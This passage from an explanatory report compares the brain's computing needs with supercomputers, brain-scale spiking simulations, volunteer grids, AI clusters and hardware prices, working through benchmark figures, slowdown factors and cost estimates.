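|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 16.3 | 23.8 | 690 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Fugaku | 442 | 204 | 2,200 | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 69.4 | 14,600 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 29.7 | 45,600 | 3.3 × 10^18 |

Frontier is 83 times as fast as Sequoia on HPL but only 1.25 times as fast on Graph500. Using Frontier's ratio of HPL to Graph500 performance instead of Sequoia's to convert AI Impacts' brain estimate to FLOP/s would therefore raise the result 66-fold, with no new evidence about the brain. At the top of AI Impacts' range, Frontier's ratio gives 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is more than Christiano thought the brain's energy supply could support.

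The ratio also depends on programming. According to the Graph500 list, the programs used on Frontier and Aurora were derived from Fugaku's, and they may suit Fugaku's design better. We have little reason to expect that evolution gave the brain the same balance between arithmetic and communication as any of these machines. A forecaster who needs a figure in FLOP/s would do better to estimate the FLOPs per spike directly, as Carlsmith did, and to compare communication only in TEPS.

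## What happens when a supercomputer runs a model the size of the brain?

Researchers have run networks with as many neurons as the human brain on two large computers. One computer took at least 65 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity, and no slowdown figure has been published for the other. Both networks consist of very simple neurons with partly random wiring, and neither network thinks or learns. These runs are good evidence that today's machines can hold and update a network of this size, but they are little evidence of whether such a network could do what a brain does.

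### How a simulation moves forward in time

The program first builds the network. It creates the neurons, decides which of them connect, and spreads them across the machine's nodes. It then advances the whole network in steps of, typically, 0.1 or 1 millisecond of brain time. Each step has three parts:

1. **Update the neurons.** The program recalculates every neuron's voltage and notes which neurons have reached the threshold and fired.
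2. **Send the spikes.** Each node tells the others which of its neurons fired, so that the news reaches every node holding a cell they connect to.
3. **Deliver the spikes.** The receiving nodes look up the affected synapses and add their strengths to the inputs of the target neurons. If a signal takes several milliseconds to travel, the program holds it back until the right step.

Most brain-sized models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which follows a single voltage, V:

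C × (change in V) ÷ (length of step) = −g × (V − E) + I

E is the resting voltage, g is how easily charge leaks out of the cell, C is how much charge it takes to change the voltage, and I is the current from the synapses. Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, is now at −60, and loses a twentieth of the difference each millisecond. In a one-millisecond step, the leak lowers the voltage by 0.5 millivolts. If the synapses raise it by 2 millivolts in the same step, it ends at −58.5. When the voltage reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the neuron.

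Running a model the size of the brain takes very little of a supercomputer's arithmetic capacity. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 4 to 40 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, so 86 billion neurons need at most 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. LineShine's HPL speed is more than 600 times that. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons is sending spikes between nodes.

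To keep up with a real brain at 1-millisecond steps, the machine must finish all three parts in a millisecond, and every node has to wait for the slowest. Programmers therefore try to overlap the work. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a program in which each graphics chip updates its neurons and hands over the spikes bound for other chips. While those travel, it delivers the spikes that stay on the same chip.

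### From the K computer to 86 billion neurons

In 2013, researchers used 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer to simulate 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, about 2% of the brain's neurons and 4% of its synapses. Simulating one second of brain activity took 2,482 seconds (41 minutes), a slowdown factor of 2,482. The table compares this run with later ones and with Compass, an IBM program that simulated the neurons of the company's brain-inspired chips.

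| Run | Machine | Neurons (billions) | Synapses (trillions) | Neuron model | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, 2013 | K computer | 1.86 | 11.1 | Simple | 2,482 |
| Compass | IBM Blue Gene/Q | 65 | 16 | Simple | 388 |
| Sheet of cortex, 2019 | K computer | 6.04 | 24.5 | Simple | 322 |
| Human-sized cerebellum | K computer | 68 | Not stated | Simple | 416 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 14,012 graphics chips | 86 | 47.8 | Simple | 65 to 119 |
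| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | 0.009 | 0.026 | Detailed | At most 32 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine | 86 | 100 | Simple | Not published |

The 2019 cortex model had more than twice as many synapses as the 2013 network and ran nearly eight times as fast, on fewer nodes of the same computer. The gain therefore came from the program and the model. The researchers divided the sheet of cortex into tiles and gave each node its own tiles, which keeps many of the local connections within a node.

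Digital Brain was the first network with the full 86 billion neurons to be built using measurements of a real brain and given a mental task. The researchers scanned a member of their own team. They set the number of neurons in each small cube of the brain according to the amount of grey matter there, and estimated the connections between cubes from a scan of the brain's long-distance fibres. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that the simulation ran 65, 78.8 and 118.8 times slower than real time when the average neuron fired 7, 15 and 30 times a second.

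Those firing rates are far above the 0.29 spikes a second estimated for a real brain, but lowering them would not speed up the simulation much. Quadrupling the rate less than doubled the run time, so most of the time went on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes. Extending the trend to 0.29 spikes a second still gives a roughly 50-fold slowdown.

The model's synapse count is further from the brain's than its neuron count is. Lu and colleagues gave each neuron an average of 1,000 incoming connections in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum. Across the whole brain, these averages give about 24 trillion connections, half the reported 47.8 trillion. The reported total may count two types of receptor at each connection separately. Even 47.8 trillion is about a fifth of the central estimate for the brain, 250 trillion.

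Part of the improvement since 2013 also comes from using a longer time step. Digital Brain used steps of 1 millisecond, compared with 0.1 milliseconds in the K computer run, so it had a tenth as many steps to calculate for each simulated second. When Lu and colleagues compared their 1-millisecond steps with steps a thousand times shorter, the voltages differed by about 5% after one simulated second, and such errors tend to grow in longer runs.

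Computer scientists at Sandia National Laboratories judged that Digital Brain used roughly a tenth of the computing speed of an exascale machine. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, concluded from this that the largest computers are about the right size to model every synapse. That is a statement about fitting the model on the machine. Running it in real time is harder:

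10^17 FLOP/s × 65 × (2.5 × 10^14 ÷ 4.78 × 10^13) ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

By this rough calculation, the same program would need a machine of about 34 exaFLOP/s to run all the brain's synapses in real time. This assumes that run time is proportional to the number of synapses and that a larger machine is just as efficient. The figure is well above the 10^18 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom list for a spiking network, and three times the 10^19 that their inputs imply, because Digital Brain's chips spent much of their time waiting for memory and messages.

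Smaller networks already run in real time. In 2019, researchers simulated a cerebellum the size of a cat's, with a billion neurons, slightly faster than real time. The cerebellum is an easy case because its wiring is regular and most of its neurons have few synapses.

### A mouse cortex in finer detail

Other researchers have used supercomputers to model fewer neurons in much more detail. In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, presented a model of a mouse's whole cortex, run on Fugaku. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. The team took the cells' properties and connections from two Allen Institute databases, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

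Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that the program divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, each with its own voltage. Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds. He added that simulations with this much detail are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when much smaller.

The model's neurons are still simpler than real ones. The developers of its software, Neulite, note that they are "perisomatic" neurons. In these, only the area around the cell body has active ion channels, and the dendrites carry signals passively. The model therefore leaves out the dendritic spikes that Dettmers and others think do much of the brain's computing.

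The run gives a rough idea of what a human-sized model of this kind would need. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaFLOP/s for the mouse simulation on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. If that speed and the slowdown of 32 describe the same run, then:

7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 32 ÷ 9 million neurons ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron

At that rate, simulating the human cortex's 16 billion neurons in real time would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, nearly 200 times LineShine's HPL speed. A real program would have to sustain the full 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the mouse simulation sustained only about 1.5% of its nodes' peak.

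Arkhipov said that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. If run time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of the monkey's brain activity would take about six hours. He warned that building one "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

### CerebroSim on LineShine

CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues described in September 2026, has the most synapses of these simulations. It has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, twice as many synapses as Digital Brain, and runs on 18,432 nodes. It again uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the number of neurons in each region and the chance that two regions connect again come from brain scans.

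Feng and colleagues developed three methods to run a network of this size efficiently. The first groups spikes into larger messages. The program runs as almost 295,000 separate processes, each of which sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message is only 357 bytes. Sent singly, messages of that size would use about 4% of a network link's capacity, because a link works near full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes.

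Standard communication software sends every process many spikes it doesn't need. CerebroSim instead passes spikes along fixed routes, and each process on a route combines the spikes bound for the same next stop. Spikes in the brain take time to reach their targets, and in this model the delay averages 76 time steps. The program can therefore send urgent spikes first and the others when the network has room, so most communication happens while the processors are calculating. This method improved the program's overall performance by between 59% and 262% compared with the standard software.

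The second method prevents processor cores from interfering with one another when they deliver spikes. Suppose two cores each have to raise the same neuron's voltage by 1 millivolt. If both read −60, calculate −59 and store it, one of the spikes has no effect. Programmers usually prevent this by locking the neuron while one core updates it, but the other core then has to wait. Feng and colleagues instead assigned each neuron to a single thread. Each thread reads the whole list of incoming spikes and handles only those for its own neurons, so no two threads change the same value.

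The third method saves memory by using spare computing capacity to recreate synapses instead of storing them. The program first chooses each neuron's connections with a random-number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. When a neuron fires, the program can reuse the seed to regenerate the same targets, strengths and delays. It stores only a compact index of which groups of neurons connect. In a test on 144 nodes, the compact index alone cut memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 22%, with little effect on run time.

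The whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times as fast on 18,432 nodes as on 4,608, the fewest that can hold it. But the benefit of adding nodes is limited. A model of half the brain used 18,432 nodes much less efficiently, because each node had too little calculation to do while it waited for messages.

Feng and colleagues report computing times of about 2,900 seconds for CerebroSim, but they don't state how much brain activity they simulated in that time. Its slowdown is therefore unknown, and the published figures don't establish whether it is faster than Digital Brain. CerebroSim's sustained speed of 24.44 petaFLOP/s doesn't establish this either, since a program that did more arithmetic for each neuron would score higher without simulating the brain any faster.

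### Does a brain-sized network behave like a brain?

These runs have mainly tested whether a machine can store a network of a certain size, update it and transmit its spikes. Showing that the network functions like a brain would take different evidence, such as the network recognising an object or remembering something. A network can have the right number of neurons and synapses without doing anything useful, because what a brain can do depends on which neurons connect and how strongly.

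CerebroSim's scans show roughly how strongly brain regions are connected, but not which individual cells connect. The program chooses those connections at random and draws the synapses' strengths and delays from bell curves. Random background input helps keep the neurons active. The synapses never change, so the network can't learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought biologists knew too little about it to set realistic values across a whole brain.

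Adding learning would also undo much of the memory saving. The program can regenerate a synapse only if it still has its original strength, so any strength changed by experience has to be stored. CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses contain no more information than the scans, rules and random seeds that produce them, so they are no substitute for 100 trillion learned values. Digital Brain has a similar limitation because, as Golosio and colleagues point out, it doesn't store individual synapses.

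CerebroSim has produced little evidence of brain-like function. Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from one region of the cortex under settings meant to represent a healthy brain and one with epilepsy. The neurons fired steadily under the healthy settings and in irregular clusters under the epileptic ones. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not seem to match real brain scans.

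Lu and colleagues tested function more directly. They tuned Digital Brain to match scans of blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in the volunteer's brain at rest. The correlation between the simulated and real signals reached 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had tuned the model to those same signals. Each small cube of cortex in the model contains more than 800,000 neurons but gives only one signal, so many different networks could produce the same scan. The team did the tuning on a network of only 200 million neurons, and much larger networks built to the same pattern gave closely matching signals.

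In a second test, the volunteer looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. The researchers used the volunteer's scans to estimate the input to the visual cortex, fed this estimate into the model instead of the pictures, and let the activity spread. The model's activity correlated with the real scans at an average of 0.53 across the brain. The team then used a formula fitted to the volunteer's real brain activity to predict the ratings from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.575. The test suggests that signals spread through the model along somewhat realistic routes, but it doesn't show that the model can see or judge a picture.

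Lu and colleagues list other omissions, including the time signals take to travel, most types of ion channel and all learning. The mouse model has more realistic cells, but Arkhipov said it also lacks learning, as well as detailed sensory input and the chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons.

Better evidence about function comes from much smaller brains. Researchers have mapped the wiring of the fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known behaviour of some of its circuits. A single graphics chip can simulate a nervous system of that size. CerebroSim has more than 500,000 times as many neurons as these models, but a measured wiring diagram lets researchers check whether a particular circuit works as it does in the animal.

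### When could a human-sized model run in real time?

Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki (2019), in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, predicted that the exascale computers of the 2020s would be able to run realistic spiking simulations of the whole brain. LineShine has now run a spiking simulation with as many neurons as the human brain, but its simple cells and random wiring make it hard to call realistic.

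Golosio and colleagues estimate that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex, with every synapse stored individually. The largest network they simulated had 230 million neurons and ran on 1,024 graphics chips. To estimate how much memory larger networks would need, they had a few chips build their share of a much bigger network without simulating any activity. The projection therefore doesn't include how much slower than real time a simulation of that size would run.

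How soon Digital Brain could run in real time depends on which part of the hardware limits its speed. Zanichelli and colleagues give the growth rates in the table below. The last column shows how long it would take at each rate to eliminate the simulation's 65-fold slowdown, assuming the same number of chips and no improvement in software.

| Limiting factor | Growth every two years | Years to become 65 times faster |
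|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 times | 8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 18 |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | 25 |

Counting from 2024, these rates put real-time speed between about 2032 and 2049. The later dates are more plausible for the same program, because memory and communication limit it more than arithmetic does. A larger cluster or better software could bring real-time speed sooner, while adding the missing synapses would delay it.

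Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated how much arithmetic two types of model the size of the human brain would need. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley channels and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. They concluded that a human-sized model would need a large cluster, but the biggest AI clusters could supply the computing power. The estimates ignore delays from computer memory and communication. Neither model includes long-term learning, so neither could form new memories.

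Some medical uses would require simulations that run much faster than a real brain. Epileptic activity can appear within seconds, but Wang and Aimone note that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months. If a simulation ran 65 times slower than real time, simulating one month would take more than five years. They also expect that adding learning and realistic dendrites would greatly increase the computation needed for each simulated second.

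Projections for more faithful models give later dates. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, Igarashi (2025) used trends in brain measurement as well as supercomputers to estimate that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be feasible around 2034, of a marmoset brain around 2044, and of a human brain probably later than 2044.

A full emulation has to meet a stricter standard. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) puts a human emulation a few decades away. Neuroscientists surveyed in *What are memories made of?* (2025) were less optimistic. Their median estimates for when an emulation would have a 50% chance of existing were around 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. A shortage of computing power can't explain the date for the worm, which has only 302 neurons.

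## Do clusters, cloud services and volunteer grids count as one large computer?

Several computers can act as one large computer only if they exchange results fast enough for the program they are running. The brain-sized simulations ran on machines whose processors share a fast network. The largest AI clusters also have such networks, but volunteer grids do not. One grid had a reported speed of more than 10^18 operations a second two years before any supercomputer on the TOP500 list did, yet it could not have run a brain-sized simulation at anything near the brain's speed. The world's AI chips together can do enough arithmetic for tens of millions of brains, at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s each, but only by running many separate programs.

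### Throughput and the speed of one program

Throughput is the total work a group of computers finishes per second, across all the programs they are running. It grows in proportion to the number of computers, as long as each one works on its own task.

A brain-like process is a single program whose parts depend on one another, so computers that share it have to exchange results at every step:

time per step = (operations per step ÷ combined speed) + time to exchange results

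Adding computers shortens only the arithmetic, not the exchange of data between them. Suppose the program needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^12 operations for each millisecond of brain time. Computers with a combined speed of 10^18 FLOP/s finish that arithmetic in one microsecond. If the exchange takes two microseconds, the whole step takes three, well within the millisecond available. If the exchange takes 30 milliseconds, the program runs 30 times slower than a brain, even though the computers have a thousand times the arithmetic speed it needs. Doubling the number of computers would save half a microsecond per step.

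### How Folding@home passed an exaflop

Folding@home is a volunteer grid that simulates proteins. A protein constantly changes shape, and researchers want to study all the shapes it takes, as the project explained in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). This work suits a grid well because different computers can explore different shapes without waiting for one another.

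When Folding@home began studying the coronavirus in early 2020, the number of volunteers rose by 1,200% in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus* (2020). On 25 March the project announced that it had passed an exaFLOP/s. AnandTech (2020) put the total at more than 1.5 exaFLOP/s, from 4.63 million processor cores and nearly 430,000 graphics chips. That was ten times the HPL score of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer.

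Part of this lead comes from how Folding@home counted. A graphics chip can calculate an exponential in one operation, while an ordinary processor needs about 20. Folding@home's *FLOPS* describes a "native" count, which treats the exponential as one operation, and an "x86" count, named after a common family of processors, which treats it as 20. Such functions are fairly rare in the project's programs, so the x86 count is only about twice as high. AnandTech's figures for Windows computers, which supplied most of the total, were 0.68 exaFLOP/s native and 1.38 exaFLOP/s x86.

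At that ratio, the whole grid's native speed was about 0.74 exaFLOP/s. Its chips were therefore not yet performing an exaFLOP/s, and its lead over Summit was fivefold rather than tenfold. The x86 count reasonably estimates how much work ordinary processors would have had to do instead, but it isn't comparable with an HPL score. HPL also requires 64-bit precision, while Folding@home's counting rules set no minimum precision.

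The total also included all computers that had returned work in the previous 50 days, even if they had since stopped running the program. Fewer computers than that were working at any moment.

A few weeks later the project reported 2.4 exaFLOP/s, more than all the supercomputers on the TOP500 list combined. Many volunteers left afterward, and the total fell well below one exaFLOP/s.

In March 2020 the grid's native speed was about 740 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for human tasks. But the average was only about 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s per graphics chip, so nearly 600 home computers would have had to work together to run one process at 10^15 FLOP/s. If human tasks need only 10^12 FLOP/s, as Freitas's estimate implies, each computer could have run its own process, for a total of 430,000. A grid is therefore most useful if Byrnes is right that a single gaming computer would probably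 be enough for human-level AI.

### Could a volunteer grid run one brain-sized network?

The following comparison uses LineShine's network speed and typical round values for the rest:

| | LineShine node | Home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a message to arrive | 2 microseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Upload speed | 1.6 terabits per second | 20 megabits per second |

Suppose 430,000 home computers simulate the brain's 86 billion neurons, with 200,000 on each. The central estimate for the whole brain is 73 trillion signals a second, so each computer has to send about 170 million a second. If the connections are random, nearly all of these signals go to other computers. At eight bytes per signal, each computer needs to upload about 11 gigabits a second, more than 500 times what its connection can carry. One second of brain activity would therefore take about nine minutes to simulate. By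 the same calculation, each node of LineShine needs to send 26 gigabytes a second, which is 13% of what its connection can carry.

Grouping a spike's signals into one message per computer would further reduce LineShine's traffic but would hardly help the grid. The grid has 430,000 computers, so few of a neuron's roughly 2,900 connections end at the same one. Each internet message also carries a few dozen bytes of addressing, several times the size of the signal.

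Storing neighbouring neurons on the same home computer would help more. If 99% of connections stayed within one computer, the upload would fall to about 110 megabits a second, still more than five times the available speed. The internet link would be fast enough only if about 99.8% of connections were local.

Delay is a smaller problem. A spike takes about a millisecond to reach a nearby neuron and can take tens of milliseconds to cross the brain. Each computer can simulate ahead until the earliest moment a spike from another computer could arrive. If the fastest signals between computers take one millisecond of brain time, a 30-millisecond internet delay slows the simulation at least 30-fold. If the programmer divides the simulated neurons so that only signals taking ten milliseconds or more travel between computers, the slowdown is threefold. Digital Brain ran at least 65 times slower than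 real time on a cluster, so even a 30-fold slowdown would not by itself make a grid slower than existing simulations.

Volunteers can also switch off their computers whenever they like. If one computer in 10,000 left each hour, the simulation would lose 43 computers an hour, each simulating 200,000 neurons. The others would have to wait while replacements loaded backup copies. At four bytes per synapse, one computer's share of the brain's synapses is about 2.3 gigabytes, which takes another volunteer 15 minutes to upload.

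An artificial neural network might suit a grid better, because its layers can pass on much less data. Suppose 580 home computers each hold part of a large language model and pass 20 kilobytes to the next computer for every token (a word or part of a word). Each transfer takes 8 milliseconds to upload and another 30 to arrive, so a token needs about 22 seconds to pass through the whole chain, even ignoring calculation time. But each computer can start on another user's token as soon as it has uploaded the last one. The chain could therefore serve about 2,750 users at once and produce 125 tokens a second in total, but each user would wait 22 seconds for every token, which is too slow for a conversation.

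### Rented clouds and AI clusters

A cluster rented from a cloud company can work as one large computer. Microsoft's Eagle, part of its Azure cloud, scores 561.2 petaFLOP/s on the TOP500 list, about 560 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Its processors worked together on a single problem to reach that score, so Eagle counts as one computer by the same test as any other machine on the list. The Graph500 record was also set on a cloud company's cluster, which shows that rented machines can match the best supercomputers at communication.

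A cloud company's computers as a whole are more like a grid, because they are spread across distant data centres. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. Data centres within that distance could exchange spikes about as fast as neighbouring neurons do, if the cables between them had enough capacity. Data centres on different continents could match the speed of only the brain's slowest connections.

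The largest private clusters now have far more low-precision computing power than any machine on the TOP500 list. The research group Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision with that of Nvidia's H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, one H100 performs up to 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second at that precision. That is about twice Carlsmith's figure of 10^15.

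The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents as of November 2026:

1.5 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 3 × 10^21 operations per second

That is three million times Carlsmith's estimate, 3,000 times the 10^18 that Sandberg and Bostrom list for a spiking network, and nearly three times Dettmers's 1.075 × 10^21. The estimate of 10^22 for an electrophysiological simulation is still more than three times as high, and such a simulation would probably need more than 8-bit precision.

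The site matches far fewer brains when measured by memory. Both the H100 and the B200 have about 80 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent, so a site of this size built from either chip would have about 120 petabytes. If every brain-like process needs its own one-byte value for each of 10^14 synapses, the site has enough memory for about 1,200 processes, even though it can do enough arithmetic for three million.

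These figures use peak speeds, and one site isn't always one computer. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. Each would normally run its own programs on its own share of the chips.

Even so, chips in an AI cluster can cooperate more closely than those in a grid. In a common training method, each computer keeps a copy of the model, learns from different examples, and then shares its proposed changes with the others. Sending 100 gigabytes of changes would take half a second over a connection like that of a LineShine node, but 11 hours over the home connection, and the computers may have to do this many thousands of times. Programmers can compress the changes or share them less often, but they would have to cut the traffic about 80,000-fold to make up the difference.

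Owners have therefore concentrated their chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems that each have more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

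### Adding up the world's computers

People have also compared the brain with all the computers in the world. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) calculated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second in 2007. The University of Southern California announced that this was roughly the number of nerve impulses in a single human brain.

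The comparison favoured the brain. The paper assumed a maximum of 10^17 impulses a second, in a passage quoted in the mailing-list post *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*. That maximum is more than a thousand times the central estimate of 73 trillion signals a second, yet the computers' total was 64 times that maximum. If one instruction is worth one FLOP, the world's general-purpose computers already equalled 6,400 brains at Carlsmith's estimate. Specialised chips, such as those for graphics, had about 30 times the capacity of the general-purpose computers.

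AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* estimated a total of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2015. AI Impacts divided yearly spending on hardware by the price of the cheapest hardware available, and assumed that computers last three years. The lower end of the resulting range was below Hilbert and López's total for 2007 with specialised chips included, so AI Impacts raised it to match. At 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, the median of the estimates AI Impacts knew of, the world's computers equalled 200 to 1,500 brains. At the lowest of those estimates, 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, they equalled up to 50 million.

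AI Impacts now says the page is out of date and may have been wrong even for 2015. To make its estimate, AI Impacts assumed that buyers spent nearly all their money on the cheapest computing power, but many were paying for other things, such as screens or storage.

A newer count covers only AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so about 16 million were probably running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

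The total has grown since then. It tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At the 2.5-fold rate, manufacturers would sell another 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. This fits with Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reports 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year.

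| What the total includes | Operations per second | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers, 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 6,400 | 6 |
| All computers, 2015 | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 | 200,000 to 1.5 million | 200 to 1,500 |
| AI chips running, end of 2025 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 32 million | 32,000 |
| AI chips sold, end of 2025 | 4 × 10^22 | 40 million | 40,000 |
| AI chips sold, end of 2026 (projected) | 1.05 × 10^23 | 105 million | 105,000 |

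The rows don't form a single trend, because the first is measured in instructions, the second in FLOP/s and the others in 8-bit operations at peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five large chip designers and leaves out phones, personal computers and gaming cards, so the world's total capacity is higher. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but these were a small part of the total because recent sales are so much larger.

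Even 105 million brains would be little more than 1% of the world's population, and the chips running at the end of 2025, at 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, could store one byte per synapse for only about 13,000. More processes could run if they shared stored values, as when one copy of a language model serves many users. But processes that learned from different experiences, as people do, would each need to store at least what they had learned separately.

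No single program could use all these chips anyway, because they belong to many companies and are in data centres around the world. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the running total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough arithmetic for 3.4 million brains at 10^15 operations per second each, but it rented them from several cloud companies and divided them between research, training and answering its users.

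## What does hardware equivalent to a brain cost?

In late 2026, chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate of what human tasks require, rent for about $3 to $7 an hour, far less than a skilled worker earns. Renting enough processing power to simulate the brain as a network of spiking neurons costs thousands of dollars an hour, and more detailed simulations cost from tens of thousands to many millions. The price also depends on memory. Renting enough AI chips to store one byte for every synapse costs about $2,000 an hour, even if the program needs very little arithmetic.

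### How a price limit moves the date

A government can buy a machine years before a household can afford one of the same speed, so a date for hardware parity means little without a price. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) set the price limit at about $1,000. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars, and he expected their successors to exceed the brain's speed within a decade. But he thought their owners would reserve them for scientific problems that nothing else could solve, since plenty of people were available to do human work. He expected AI researchers to have to wait until the 2020s for cheap machines.

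Grace thought this limit was far too low. A $1,000 computer that lasts three years and works 40 hours a week costs 16 cents an hour, several hundred times less than it could earn. A computer that replaced a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years would be worth about $1 million, so someone should be willing to build one at that price.

The two limits differ by a factor of 1,000, and the time prices take to fall that far depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. Moravec believed that computers' performance was doubling every year in the late 1990s. In 2015, Grace estimated a tenfold improvement in price every four years. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) reports a recent slowdown to tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* measures a 49% yearly improvement in AI chips since 2023.

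| Improvement in performance per dollar | Years to become 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 10 |
| Tenfold every four years | 12 |
| 49% a year | 17 |
| Tenfold every 10 to 16 years | 30 to 48 |

Two forecasters who agree completely about the brain can therefore disagree by decades about when parity will arrive.

Sandberg and Bostrom asked when a $1 million project could afford enough hardware. They gave two dates for each level of detail, one from the trend in retail computers and one from the trend in supercomputers:

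| Simulation | Retail trend | Supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | 2087 | 2044 |

The retail trend was a tenfold improvement every 6.4 years, and the supercomputer trend was one every 3.7 years. However, the supercomputer dates don't seem to fit a $1 million budget. Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, reached 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $100 million. Three tenfold improvements on the supercomputer trend would bring a machine of that class to 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019, the date given. One million dollars would have bought only 10^13 FLOP/s in 2008, and the same trend would reach 10^18 FLOP/s for that price in about 2026.

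Kurzweil used Moravec's limit of $1,000 but a much higher estimate of the brain's speed. *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way, lists his predictions that $1,000 would buy the capability of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049, and that one cent would buy the same in 2037 and 2059. These predictions follow his argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technological progress speeds up. Scientific American's *Merging of mind and machine* gives the rate he saw at the time, which was a doubling of speed per dollar every year. For the price of one brain's capability to fall from $1,000 to one cent in 14 years, it would have to halve every ten months.

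### Prices in 2015

In April 2015, Grace estimated that one FLOP/s cost about $10^-13 an hour. Multiplying this by each estimate of the brain's computing speed gives an hourly price for equivalent hardware. She compared these prices with the cost of a worker at $100 an hour, and assumed that hardware prices would keep falling tenfold every four years.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Price per hour in 2015 | Year the price reaches $100 an hour |
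|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Spiking network | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

If Moravec was right about the brain, and hardware mattered much more than software, Grace wrote, the robot revolution should already have begun.

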